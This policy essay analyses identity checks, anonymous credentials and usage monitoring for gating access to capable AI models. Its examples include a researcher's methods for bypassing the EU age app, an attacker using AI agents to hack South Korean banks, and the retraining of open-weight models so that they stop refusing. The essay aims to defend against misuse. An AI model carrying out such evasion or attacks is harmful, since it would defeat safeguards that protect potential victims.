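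A toy version of F can raise the service's number to the power of the user's secret, mod 23. Suppose Ana's secret is 6 and two AI companies have the numbers 5 and 7. Her tag is 5⁶ mod 23 = 8 at the first company and 7⁶ mod 23 = 4 at the second. If the first company bans her, it adds 8 to its list. If she returns with a new email address and internet connection, her phone will still produce 8, and any other number will fail the proof. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can calculate the secret from a tag or tell that two companies' tags belong to the same person.

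Designers can vary the rule by changing the inputs to F. If they add the current year, every ban ends on 31 December. If they add a counter that runs from 1 to 3, each person can have three accounts that the service can't link to each other.

A ban applies only to Ana's current secret, so she could escape it if she could get a new secret by reporting her phone lost. Her passport number would be a poor replacement for the secret. She can't choose the number, but anyone who knew it, including the government and every hotel that had copied her passport, could calculate her tags and find her accounts.

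### Europe's age app

The European Union is making the largest attempt to put these ideas into everyday use. Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026) describes a free app that the European Commission presented in April. A user proves her age once to an approved body, such as a bank or post office. When a website requires an age check, the app confirms only whether she is above the age limit.

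The European Commission's *Threat Model* describes the process. The issuer puts about 30 signed proofs on the phone, which last up to three months. The website sends the app a fresh random number, the user approves with a PIN or fingerprint, and the app sends a zero-knowledge proof tied to that number, so nobody can record and reuse it. If the phone can't make zero-knowledge proofs, the app sends one of the signed proofs itself and then deletes it. The website checks the issuer against a public EU list without contacting the issuer. The app deliberately gives websites no user identifier, so they can't use the app to limit each person to one account or enforce a ban.

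The published design doesn't let an issuer track every use of its credentials, contrary to EFF's objection. With a plain proof, an issuer that secretly kept copies could identify a visitor, but only if the website cooperated. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this because it leaves the website with nothing that the issuer could match to its records.

The app that people could download has been weaker than this design. EDRi's *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* criticised an earlier specification that recommended zero-knowledge proofs but didn't require them. According to Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app*, these proofs were ready to activate on Android in April but still missing on iPhones. The European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* made them mandatory in August, with plain proofs as a fallback.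 But EFF reported that month that the zero-knowledge proofs worked only in a demonstration build, not in the public version.

Researchers also found security flaws within hours of the launch. heise online's *EU age verification app* reports that the consultant Paul Moore could reset the limit on PIN guesses by editing a simple file and turn off the fingerprint check. TechRadar's *The EU's age verification app has a privacy problem* reports that he also found unencrypted photos and biometric data. The Commission said it had fixed that flaw in a version released on 17 April.

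In July Moore got past an updated version of the app in two ways, which he described for TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity*. He built a browser extension that imitated the app but left out the ID check. He then built another that forwarded a website's QR code to a phone elsewhere, which automatically approved it with a genuine proof. Moore says both methods will still work whatever protection the Commission adds.

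He is probably too pessimistic about the imitation app. The specification requires issuers to confirm that an app is genuine before giving it any proofs, and the published code is a template that countries have to complete before they rely on it. The forwarding attack is harder to stop because the proof is real. The app's default method checks that the phone is near the browser, which should block a distant phone, but a website that uses the older fallback method loses this protection. Celi argues more generally in *When ZKPs aren't enough and what it means for age verification policy* that a system can fail even when its proofs are sound.

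France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland are piloting the age app. In September the Commission expected it to be available throughout the EU by the end of 2026. The broader digital identity wallets, which will also hold documents such as driving licences and education records, are running late. Member states have until 24 December to offer one. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 would miss the deadline, and Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quotes a Latvian official who expects almost no country to meet it.

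The delay could affect AI companies. According to Burt (2026), in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*, the Commission's proposed Kids Act would extend age checks to AI services and rely on the wallets to carry them out in the long term. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to approve the act.

### Proof of being a person

AI companies could use the same tools for facts other than age. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that shows only that its holder is a real person. Researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft contributed to the paper. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential, and the person would appear under a different pseudonym at each service. Neither the services nor the issuers could connect these pseudonyms, even by working together. The proposal relies on AI systems being unable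 to turn up in person or break strong cryptography.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers of personhood credentials, so that no single government or company can shut someone out of the internet. But if an AI company accepts five issuers, one person can open five accounts and still have one left after four bans. Even so, a reseller who wanted 5,000 accounts would need at least 1,000 people. The credentials would therefore suit free trials and limits on ordinary accounts. They don't verify a person's job or intentions, so they are a weak basis for access to hacking tools.

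### Proof of nationality or profession

A zero-knowledge proof from a passport chip could show that a user is an American citizen. With such a system, Anthropic might have kept its models available to many Americans during the June 2026 export order without collecting passport images. Americans without a valid passport would still have lost access, at least until they found another document with digitally signed data.

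Ana can prove that she is an American citizen, but she can't prove that she has no other citizenship, because a dual national can choose to show only one passport. Nationality proofs therefore make a rule that admits Americans much easier to enforce than one that excludes citizens of a particular country.

For a professional licence, the main obstacle is finding an issuer. A medical regulator or an association of security testers would have to sign credentials in a standard format and keep them up to date. AI companies would also have to decide which of the world's many professional bodies to trust, much as Anthropic already does by listing acceptable accreditations for testing firms.

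### Paying without a name

An anonymous credential does little for a user's privacy if she then pays with her own bank card. In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Buterin propose a way for a user to buy access to a model without having her requests linked to her or to one another. The system would use Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that Buterin co-founded.

The user's software creates a secret, k, and pays a deposit, D, into a program on the blockchain. It also adds a hash of k to a public list of depositors. Each request uses the next ticket in a series numbered i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The company charges a maximum price, C, in advance and later signs a refund for whatever the request didn't use. With each request, the software makes a zero-knowledge proof that its hash is somewhere on the list and that the user can afford the ticket:

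(i + 1) × C ≤ D + R

R is the total of her refunds so far. Suppose she deposits $100, the maximum price per request is 50 cents and each answer costs 20 cents. She could make 200 requests without refunds, but a 30-cent refund after each one lets her make 498. The company knows that somebody has paid for each request but not who.

To stop her from using a ticket twice, the software also sends a point on the line y = k + ax, where k is her secret. It calculates the slope, a, from k and the ticket number, and it calculates x from the message. A single point reveals nothing about k, because lines with every possible value of k pass through it. If she sends two different messages with the same ticket, they give two points on the same line, and anyone who has both can calculate k. For example, the points (2, 11) and (4, 17) give a slope of 6/2 = 3, so k is 11 − 3 × 2 = 5. The company can then use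 her secret to claim her deposit.

Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit for breaches of the company's content rules, which can't be proved mathematically in the same way. The company can destroy this deposit if, for example, a user asks for help with a weapon, but it can't keep the money, so it gains nothing from false accusations. The ticket is designed to hide its owner, and their original post doesn't explain how the blockchain program would find the right deposit.

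Readers of the proposal raised other problems. One who had worked on serving models pointed out that response times and answer lengths could let a company group requests by user. He suggested selling answers in a few fixed sizes, though he thought this would waste 20–40% of the cost. Another noted that the blockchain shows who made a deposit, so an observer would know that someone uses private AI services before she sends a prompt. Several argued that people's prompts would identify them anyway. A defender replied that hiding the payment is still useful, as encrypting web traffic is, even though websites can recognise browsers in other ways.

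A company could do something similar without a blockchain. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (2026), a draft from the Internet Research Task Force, describes credits that customers buy from a company and later spend there anonymously, with any change also returned anonymously. The company would know who its customers were but not which of them sent a given request. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposes related methods to limit how much traffic AI agents send to websites.

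These systems suit ordinary questions better than dangerous work. If a company can't connect one request to the next, it can't notice that someone has split an attack into 50 harmless-looking steps. For a hacking model, it makes more sense to let the company see everything an account does but not who owns it.

### A protocol for a security researcher

Ana wants access to a model that helps with hacking. An association of security researchers could act as the issuer, and the process could work like this:

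1. Ana shows the association her passport, takes a selfie and provides evidence of her work, such as published credits for finding flaws. The association checks that she has not enrolled before.
2. Her phone creates a secret and sends the association a commitment, which fixes the secret without revealing it. The association signs a credential containing the commitment, the words "security researcher" and an expiry date, which is the same for everyone that week.
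3. When Ana opens an account, the AI company sends her phone a random number. The phone replies with her tag, F(secret, company), and a zero-knowledge proof tied to that number. This proves that an approved issuer signed her credential, that it describes her as a security researcher, that it has not expired and that the tag comes from the secret inside it.
4. The company searches for the tag among its open and banned accounts. If the tag is new, the company opens an account and registers a physical security key for future logins.
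5. Ana pays with anonymous credits. The company monitors her requests under the account as it would anyone's.
6. Each week her phone renews the credential and sends the company a fresh proof with the same tag. To renew, it has to prove to the association that the secret has not changed.
7. If Ana breaks the rules, the company bans the tag. She can appeal by proving that the tag is hers, still without giving her name.

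| Party | What it learns | What the protocol hides from it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Ana's name, passport, face and work; when she renews | Which companies she uses, her tags and her requests |
| AI company | That she is an approved researcher; her tag and all her requests | Her name, passport and face |
| Another AI company | A different tag, if she joins | Any link to her first account |

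Lost phones make bans harder to enforce. If the association refuses to accept a new secret, an honest researcher who loses her phone also loses her credential. If it always accepts one, banned users can evade their bans by reporting a lost phone. It could allow one replacement a year, but then a ban would be certain to hold only until the user's next replacement. Ana could also keep an encrypted backup of her secret, but a backup is easier to steal or sell than a secret locked inside a phone.

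### Lending, resale and withdrawn credentials

Anonymous credentials make it harder to investigate whether a user has lent theirs out, because the company has no photograph to compare with a new selfie. The European Commission accepts that a willing adult who is present can always pass a check for a child, and that adults could sell this as a service. It rejected a face scan at every use as too invasive. It suggests limiting how many batches of proofs each person can get, and it makes the proofs expire within three months. Each batch is capped at about 30 uses, but the cap seems to apply only to plain proofs, because a phone can make many zero-knowledge proofs from one signed document. A borrowed credential may therefore be more useful when it relies on these more private proofs.

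Tags make lending a credential riskier. If Ana lends hers and the borrower misuses it, the company bans Ana's tag, and she can't get another. This should discourage researchers who need the model for their work, but not a retired researcher who wants money. The association can't punish Ana, because the company can't identify her from the banned tag. A physical key and weekly proofs at least force a buyer to keep in regular contact with the seller.

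An issuer may also need to cancel a credential early, for example after a researcher is convicted of extortion. The EU app has no way to cancel individual proofs. The European Commission considers a three-month validity period acceptable for a yes-or-no answer about age, and advises services with higher stakes to add a list of cancelled credentials. In Ana's protocol, credentials expire weekly, so a cancellation takes effect within seven days. A phone could instead prove that its credential is not on a cancellation list, without revealing which credential it holds. That would work faster but add another system that can fail.

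### Dishonest issuers

Even if the association and the AI company compare records, they can't match the association's names to the company's tags. But an issuer can still cheat by creating credentials for people who don't exist. An intelligence service that controlled an issuer could invent 1,000 security researchers, and the AI company would see 1,000 valid tags.

A thief who stole an issuer's signing key could also forge proofs. In the EU system, these could circulate for up to three months. The usual defences are special hardware to protect the key, outside audits and a list from which authorities can quickly remove an issuer. They make fraud riskier, but the AI company still has to trust the issuer's staff.

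### What still identifies a user

Even if the proof reveals nothing about Ana, other data may identify her. The AI company sees her internet address, her browser and the hours she works. If her phone renews its credential at 9:02 and sends a proof to the company at 9:03, the association and the company could link the two events by comparing times. The phone should renew at random times, and a privacy tool such as Tor can hide her address, but neither measure keeps her anonymous if she pastes in a report with her name on it.

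Anonymity also depends on how many people could have made the same proof. Suppose the association has 12,000 members. If the credential shows Ana's country, and 3% of members live there, only 360 people fit. If it also shows an expiry date, and members are spread evenly across 13 weekly dates, only about 28 people fit, and her writing style might identify her. This is why the protocol gives everyone the same expiry date and reveals only a broad profession. Someone in a tiny field, such as research on the smallpox virus, may have little anonymity however good the cryptography is.

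### Dependence on Apple and Google

A credential is easier to copy or sell if its owner can extract the secret from their phone. Issuers therefore want phones with secure chips and proof that nobody has altered the app. They often rely on checks that Apple and Google provide, so these companies can influence who gets a credential. People who use an independent operating system or don't have a smartphone may not be able to get one.

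The EU specification accepts older phones without secure chips because the European Commission thought excluding their owners would be worse than the added risk. An issuer could reasonably be stricter for access to a hacking model, and could offer a smart card to people who don't want to depend on a phone company. Even a secure phone won't protect a credential from a government with advanced spyware.

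### Investigating accounts without names

Anonymous payment would hide shared payment methods, one of the clues that helped Anthropic find large groups of fraudulent accounts. Tags would make such groups harder to build, since each account would need a different person, but they wouldn't show that one company was paying them all. The AI company could still use the timing and wording of requests as clues.

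Separate tags would hinder investigations across companies more. A person banned by Anthropic would have a different tag at OpenAI, so the two companies couldn't share a ban. They could agree on a common tag, F(secret, "AI hacking tools"), for their most dangerous models. A ban at one company, fair or not, would then apply at every company using that tag, and the companies could combine their records of each person's activity. These risks are good reasons to limit a common tag to a few models and require a proper appeal.

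### Sealed names

Some designers propose conditional de-anonymisation, in which a user stays anonymous unless an agreed group of people decides to identify her. When Ana opens her account, her phone encrypts her record number at the association and sends it to the AI company. The company can't decrypt the number, but a zero-knowledge proof shows that it is the right one. If the company suspects a serious crime, it takes its evidence to a group of key-holders, who can decrypt the number so that the association can look up her name.

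The key-holders can split the key so that none of them can act alone. The method extends the one that catches people who reuse a ticket. Two points are enough to fix a straight line, but a parabola needs three. If a court, a regulator, a civil liberties group and two universities each hold one point on a parabola whose starting value is the key, any three of them can recover the key, while any two learn nothing about it.

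Supporters can argue that this preserves privacy for nearly everyone while still letting investigators find a suspect. The AI company would also not have to store passport images that hackers could steal.

Anonymity would now depend on how the key-holders behave. A government could order them to open records, hackers could steal their key shares, or a new law could extend a system meant for planned attacks on power grids to copyright or political speech. Choosing key-holders in different countries makes secret pressure harder, and publishing the number of records opened would expose a sudden increase. But a government could still pass a law that applies to enough key-holders to open records. This arrangement also fails the standard that Adler and colleagues set for personhood credentials, which requires that nobody can trace a user even if issuers and services collude.

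Another concern is that someone who copies the sealed records today could open them in 20 years if the encryption becomes breakable. The AI company can reduce this risk by deleting each record soon after an account closes, but investigators often learn about a crime months later, when the record may already be gone.

A sealed name may also belong to the wrong person. If a criminal borrows Ana's credential, the key-holders will identify Ana. She may lead the police to the criminal, or may know him only as an anonymous buyer who paid in cryptocurrency. The case for sealed names is therefore fairly strong for a small group of vetted professionals, who have careers to lose and have already given an association their names. It is much weaker for ordinary chatbot users, since a system that could identify hundreds of millions of people would be very tempting to misuse.

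## Which kinds of misuse does each design prevent?

Identity checks work best against people who act on impulse or have a career to lose. They are much less effective against organised groups, which can buy, borrow or steal a verified account, and they do nothing to stop someone who can do the same job with a model that needs no account. A check may be worthwhile for the few thousand people who want help with hacking or pathogens, even if it would be wasteful to require it of hundreds of millions of chatbot users.

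### How a check can reduce harm

An identity check can deter people from attempting misuse. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an American think tank's guide to controls on synthetic DNA, illustrates deterrence with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police find a stolen car. Fewer than 2% of cars had one, but car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid. An ID check can have a similar effect on people who expect the police to trace them by name. It won't deter someone who has borrowed a passport or lives where the police are unlikely to act.

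The provider can also refuse access, though a passport alone gives it few grounds to do so. It can turn away people on a sanctions list, people it has already banned and, if it also asks about their work, people with no plausible need for the model, but anyone else with a genuine passport gets in.

An identity check can make a ban last. Without one, a banned user can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge killer did. Lasting bans help against people who offend repeatedly, such as scammers, but they can't prevent a disaster caused by a user's first offence.

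A name can also lead investigators to the person responsible, even if the check did not prevent the misuse, as long as the police can reach that person.

Identity checks also benefit legitimate users, because a provider that knows which users are security researchers can relax its safeguards for them while keeping strict ones for everyone else, as OpenAI does. But anyone who passes the check can then do more damage, so combining a weak check with much looser safeguards could increase the total risk.

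### Five adversaries and four designs

The table rates each design against five kinds of adversary. An impulsive individual is angry or curious and has no plan. A criminal group wants money and can buy what it needs. A rival laboratory wants millions of answers to train its own model on. A state service is a spy agency or a hacking team that works for one. A verified insider passes every check honestly, for example as a penetration tester, and then misuses the access.

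Inference here means guessing from an account's behaviour that its owner is a risk, which overlaps with ordinary monitoring. The anonymous credential in the last column includes a one-per-person tag. Evidence is strong if it comes from large surveys or many documented cases, moderate if from a few cases or another field, and weak if it is mostly reasoning.

| Adversary | Self-attestation | Inference from behaviour | Verified identity | Anonymous credential |
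|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive individual | Low: a false answer takes seconds. Strong evidence, from age checks | Low to medium: finds obvious cases, but a new account offers little to go on. Moderate | High: the user must give a name and take some trouble, and may give up. Moderate, from age checks | Medium: the trouble remains and a ban lasts, but the user has no name to lose. Weak |
| Criminal group | Low: groups open false accounts in bulk. Strong | Medium: bulk accounts and stolen logins leave patterns, but groups return. Moderate | Medium: accounts cost more, but sellers and thieves supply them. Moderate | Medium: each account needs a different person, but a lent credential is hard to investigate. Weak |
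| Rival laboratory | Low: resellers and front companies supply the accounts. Strong, from distillation | Medium: heavy, repetitive use stands out, but bans cause only short delays. Strong | Medium: limits per person and ownership checks raise the cost of large campaigns. Weak | Medium: tags limit the number of accounts but hide who is paying for them. Weak |
| State service | Low: agents can lie too. Moderate | Low: agents can be patient and keep their use modest. Weak | Low: a state can issue genuine passports in false names. Weak | Low: a state can also control an issuer. Weak |
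| Verified insider | Low: the insider's honest answers already qualify. Weak | Medium: odd work may stand out, but much misuse looks like the job. Weak | Low at entry, high afterwards: the insider leaves a real name. Weak | Low at entry, medium afterwards: a ban lasts, but the provider has no name. Weak |

Eleven of the 20 ratings rest on weak evidence. These include all five ratings for anonymous credentials, because no large AI company appears to use such credentials to control access to a model. A trial could change those ratings quickly.

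The ratings for state services are low mainly because these services can easily afford to buy verified accounts. North Korean hackers stole $2.02 billion in digital assets in 2025, according to InsiderPH's *CrowdStrike flags AI-driven cyberattacks on global financial firms* (2026). At $50 each, that would buy about 40 million verified accounts. Some state hackers may not need an account. The South Korean security company Genians found several signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, has run language models on its own computers.

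A state agent can also become an insider. InsiderPH reports that criminals increasingly use AI-generated identities and recruitment scams to get inside companies. Someone who got a job at an approved testing firm this way would probably never go through the AI company's own check, because the AI company examines the firm's credentials and accepts the firm's assurance that it has checked its staff.

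### Everyone, or only those who apply

Because malicious users are rare, a check applied to everybody can refuse far more legitimate users than malicious ones. Suppose a hypothetical service has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are malicious, and its check stops 90% of the malicious users and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest. The check would stop 900 malicious users and refuse 199,980 legitimate ones, or about 222 for each malicious user stopped.

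The provider could instead apply the check only to people who want a risky capability. Suppose 50,000 people apply and 200 are malicious. The same check stops 180 malicious applicants and refuses 996 legitimate ones, or between five and six for each malicious one it stops.

The difference affects how the provider can handle its mistakes. If an employee spends 15 minutes reviewing each refusal, the check on applicants creates about 290 hours of work, which one person could finish in less than two months. The check on everyone creates about 50,000 hours, a year's work for 25 people. At that scale, the provider would be tempted to automate the reviews or not offer them.

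The narrower check lets 800 malicious users keep their ordinary accounts, so the provider has to rely on its classifiers to keep the risky capability from them. It also gives 20 malicious applicants access to that capability, and these could well be the most capable, since they beat the check.

It is also generous to assume that an ID check would stop 90% of malicious applicants. A fraud check can plausibly catch 90% of forged passports, but it would miss a malicious applicant with a genuine passport and no record. To come close to 90%, the provider would have to examine what applicants do for a living and why they want access.

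### When one success is enough

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 groups want a dangerous model and each independently has a 10% chance of getting in. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so the check offers little protection if a single group could cause a catastrophe. The same check would stop 18 of the 20 on average, which would please a regulator trying to keep teenagers off a pornography site.

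To get the chance that at least one group succeeds down to 10%, the provider would have to cut each group's chance to about 0.5%. A remote ID check is unlikely to do that alone, since NIST lets automated document checks accept up to 10% of forgeries.

Real groups' chances of getting in are not independent. If all 20 buy their accounts from the same reseller, they may all get in or all fail. In that extreme case, the chance that any of them gets in is only 10%, but if one does, all 20 dangerous groups have access at once.

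Adding another safeguard helps more than small improvements to the ID check. If monitoring independently caught nine in ten of the groups that got past the check before they did any harm, each group's chance of success would fall to 1%, and the chance that at least one group succeeds would fall to 18%. The provider loses part of this protection if it loosens its classifiers for everyone who passes the ID check.

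### Which lessons of age checks carry over

The simplest failures of online age checks would probably recur in identity checks for AI, because exploiting them took no skill. If a 12-year-old can get in by giving a false birth date, a criminal can exploit a similar gap. The lessons about repeated attempts and about passport scans accumulating through appeals also apply, since both problems result from how the checks work rather than from who takes them.

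The evasion rates themselves carry over only as a minimum, because a criminal group can pay specialists who sell verified accounts for a living.

Australia's social media ban for children may become more effective as more of them leave a platform, because the platform is less attractive to children whose friends have gone. This effect has no obvious equivalent in AI. Shutting one hacker out of a model does not make the model less attractive to other hackers, and it may make accounts more valuable.

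An age check can be worthwhile even if many minors get past it, and the same is true of identity checks meant to prevent fraud or harassment using AI. A check that halved the number of people using a chatbot to write romance scams would do a lot of good even if thousands continued. This reasoning applies less well to pathogens or power grids, where one successful attack could do more harm than many prevented ones would have done.

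### Open-weight models some months behind

In response to Britain's age checks, some people switched to sites without checks, while others gave up. People denied access to a frontier model can likewise switch to an open-weight model, but some will give up.

Switching to an open-weight model to avoid an identity check has more drawbacks than switching pornography sites to avoid an age check. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a hacker who switches gets a less capable assistant. Running a large open-weight model privately also takes expensive chips and some skill, although many companies sell access to ones they host.

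An ID check on a closed model protects a particular capability only until an open-weight model matches it. After that, the check no longer keeps the capability from anyone determined. The developer can't recall the open-weight model or see what people do with it, and users can retrain it to stop refusing. So a provider has to keep moving its checks to newer capabilities, and each check mostly just delays misuse. A delay of a few months could still be valuable if software companies use it to fix the flaws that the new models find.

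Anthropic has proposed scoring techniques for getting round a model's safeguards partly by how far they take the user beyond already widely available tools, including weaker AI models. This test could help decide what still needs an identity check. The weakness that led to the June 2026 export order would have scored low by that standard. In Anthropic's tests, other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit, so even a perfect nationality check on Claude's users would not have kept that help from foreigners.

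### The attacks on South Korean banks

In late September 2026, someone began using AI to help hack South Korean financial companies. The attacks exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, according to Smalley's *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026). They targeted at least nine banks, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026).

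The security company CrowdStrike described the attacker's tools in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The main one was ARTEX, a free Chinese program that directs a language model to look for weaknesses in networks. Its web page has a warning against using it on live systems, but nobody checks how people use it.

The attacker used models from several companies. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, reports that ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model. The attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, and asked Claude to help find groups that trade in stolen Korean data. Claude Code can work with other companies' models, so its use doesn't prove that Claude did the hacking. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026)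 says it is unclear which model ran the attacker's other sessions.

CrowdStrike found a possible suspect because the attacker was careless. It linked all the attacks to one internet address, where it found an ARTEX installation and an open folder. A document there led to a second address, in Hong Kong, where more open folders held the attacker's AI session histories. In one session the attacker had asked for a CV for a security researcher and supplied personal details, including an age of 26 and a location in Guangdong, China.

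*Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) argues that an identity register for AI users would have done no better, because the attacker was "hiding behind nothing at all". But *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that, according to police, most of the 28 internet addresses identified by then served to hide the attacker's real traces. The details in the CV are also doubtful. The attacker first entered a birth date that would make the person 19, and a man who answered the phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter. Police do not appear to have announced an arrest.

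A passport scan would have been a better lead than this CV, and most investigators don't have even a CV to work from. According to The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026), South Korean financial companies have reported 18 suspected overseas attacks since 2024, and the attackers remain unidentified in 16 of them. Attackers are therefore hard to identify, and identity checks could in principle help.

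Identity checks would have helped here only if the attacker had needed a checked account. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, so any name on the account would have been the reseller's. Police could have asked the reseller who its customer was, but it might have kept no records or given them a false name. Even if every rented model had required a passport, the attacker could have downloaded a model instead, since DeepSeek and Zhipu have published the weights of many of their models. Avis's conclusion about prevention therefore seems right, though for a different reason.

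South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said after the attacks that AI now lets people hack easily without specialised skills. If he is right, more of the dangerous attackers will be lone amateurs, who are easier to deter than organised groups. That strengthens the case for checks on the most capable models, but it also makes open-weight models more of a problem, because amateurs can use those too.

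### How DNA companies check their customers

Companies that make synthetic DNA have more experience with a similar problem. Biologists order genetic sequences online, and the companies make and ship them. Nearly all customers have good reasons for ordering, but someone could try to assemble a dangerous virus from the pieces. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, about 70% of them in the United States, China and the European Union.

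In the United States, the checks have usually depended on what the customer orders. In its guide to the federal rules of the time, the Center for Health Security (2025) told companies to assess every customer's identity and, if an order contained a "sequence of concern", such as part of a dangerous pathogen, to also establish that the customer had a legitimate use for it. AI companies similarly ask for more evidence before they relax safeguards on hacking or biology.

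The more thorough check is getting cheaper. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted checks on a customer's background cost $1.18 each, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. At those prices, checking the 50,000 applicants in the earlier example would cost $59,000 with AI assistance instead of $702,000. Checking all 10 million accounts would cost $11.8 million, so the 199,980 users wrongly refused are now a stronger objection to checking everyone than the cost.

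But companies can know who a customer is and still miss the danger. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested this by having his lab order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. In *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, he calls getting them "surprisingly easy", even from companies that screen orders. The Genetic Literacy Project (2024) reports that 36 of 38 companies shipped fragments, including 12 of the 13 in an industry group whose members promise to screen. The customer was an organisation that does no laboratory experiments, and the delivery address was an office. Only one company detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

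The buyer also ordered the fragments from many suppliers, none of which could see what the others had sent. Someone planning an attack with AI can likewise ask Claude for one part and ChatGPT for another. Anonymous credentials with a different tag at each company would make this even harder to notice.

A 2025 study reached a similar conclusion. Critics hotly debated its methods, but IFP says several unpublished tests have since confirmed that screening across the industry is inadequate. IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, so there is no good evidence yet on whether better screening would prevent attacks.

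IFP nevertheless argues that one careless supplier doesn't undo everyone else's screening. It modelled a buyer who picks suppliers, risks being caught and may try again. In the model, screening achieved almost nothing when few companies did it, improved rapidly once 50–60% did, and reduced the risk meaningfully at about 70–80%. IFP advocates mandatory screening, and its figures depend on "strategic ambiguity", meaning that the buyer can't tell which suppliers screen. It opposes publishing a list of the companies that do, because the list would show an attacker which ones to avoid.

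AI companies can't count on this ambiguity. They publish their verification rules so that customers can follow them, and it is well known that people can run downloaded models without an identity check. Even if 80% of AI companies checked their users, an attacker would know which alternatives to use. The same coverage would therefore probably prevent less misuse in AI than in DNA synthesis.

The US government made customer checks a condition of research funding on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy DNA only from certified suppliers, and that the policy takes full effect in October 2027. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least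 eight years. Those records would help investigators, but hackers could steal years of customer data.

Under the policy, NIST will test suppliers by posing as an attacker, instead of relying on what they say about themselves. AI companies' identity checks lack this kind of testing. The US government has tested the classifiers on Anthropic's models, but it does not appear to test whether a forged passport or a front company would get someone into a cyber programme.

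*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Esvelt welcomes the policy but sees ways round it. An attacker could order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them together, and the rules don't cover scientists without federal money. The policy also covers benchtop machines, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that this rule doesn't cover the many machines already in use. Open-weight models that people have already downloaded present a similar problem, because the seller can add controls to the next version but not to the one the customer already has. Unlike those models, though, the machines eventually wear out.

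### Classifiers and usage monitoring

A safety classifier examines the request, regardless of who sent it. It can therefore stop an anonymous stranger, a thief with a stolen login and a verified insider alike, which no identity check can do. Its mistakes also do less harm. A programmer wrongly blocked by a classifier loses one answer or gets it from a weaker model, while one wrongly refused by an identity check may lose access to the model altogether.

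Anthropic uses this tolerance for mistakes deliberately, setting its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous. It calls this extra blocking a "safety margin". Someone who finds a minor way round the classifier then usually gets answers only to requests within the margin, which do little harm. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. It still thinks that probably no AI model can be made completely resistant to such tricks.

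Identity checks are most useful when attackers and defenders ask for the same thing, such as a working exploit, because telling them apart requires information about the person. An accreditation or a record of reporting security flaws makes a defensive purpose much more likely, though it doesn't prove good intentions.

Monitoring has the best record of the three against organised groups, as the distillation cases show. It is also the main protection against insiders and people who sell verified accounts. But it often works only after some harm has happened, and it requires storing users' conversations for a while, which many people would mind more than showing a passport.

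Identity checks and monitoring are more useful together. A reviewer who sees an account attacking a hospital's network can judge the activity better if she knows the account belongs to a security testing firm and can ask the firm for proof of the hospital's permission. If the firm has no permission, the provider can ban it, and a verified customer will find the ban harder to escape. Anonymous credentials can also make a ban last, but the reviewer would know the user's profession but not whom to contact.

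### What checks on computing power add

Compute providers can check people who bring their own model and so never deal with a model company. This matters most for rival laboratories. A laboratory that has copied millions of answers from Claude still needs a lot of chips to train a model on them, and it can't split the training among thousands of small accounts as easily as it can split questions.

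Current rules would miss most smaller attackers. The US threshold for remote use by Chinese companies equals about 760 H100 chips, but a criminal can often run a large open-weight model on a single server with about eight. The unfinished US draft rule of 2024 set no computing threshold for identity checks. A similar rule in Hong Kong might have given South Korean police a name for the address that held the bank attacker's files, whichever AI model the attacker had used.

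A rule that covered every small server would again face the problem that offenders are rare. Millions of people rent servers to run shops, games and websites, and a provider that wrongly refused 2% of them would do far more harm to ordinary customers than to hackers. The rule would also miss anyone who owns suitable chips, as Kimsuky may.
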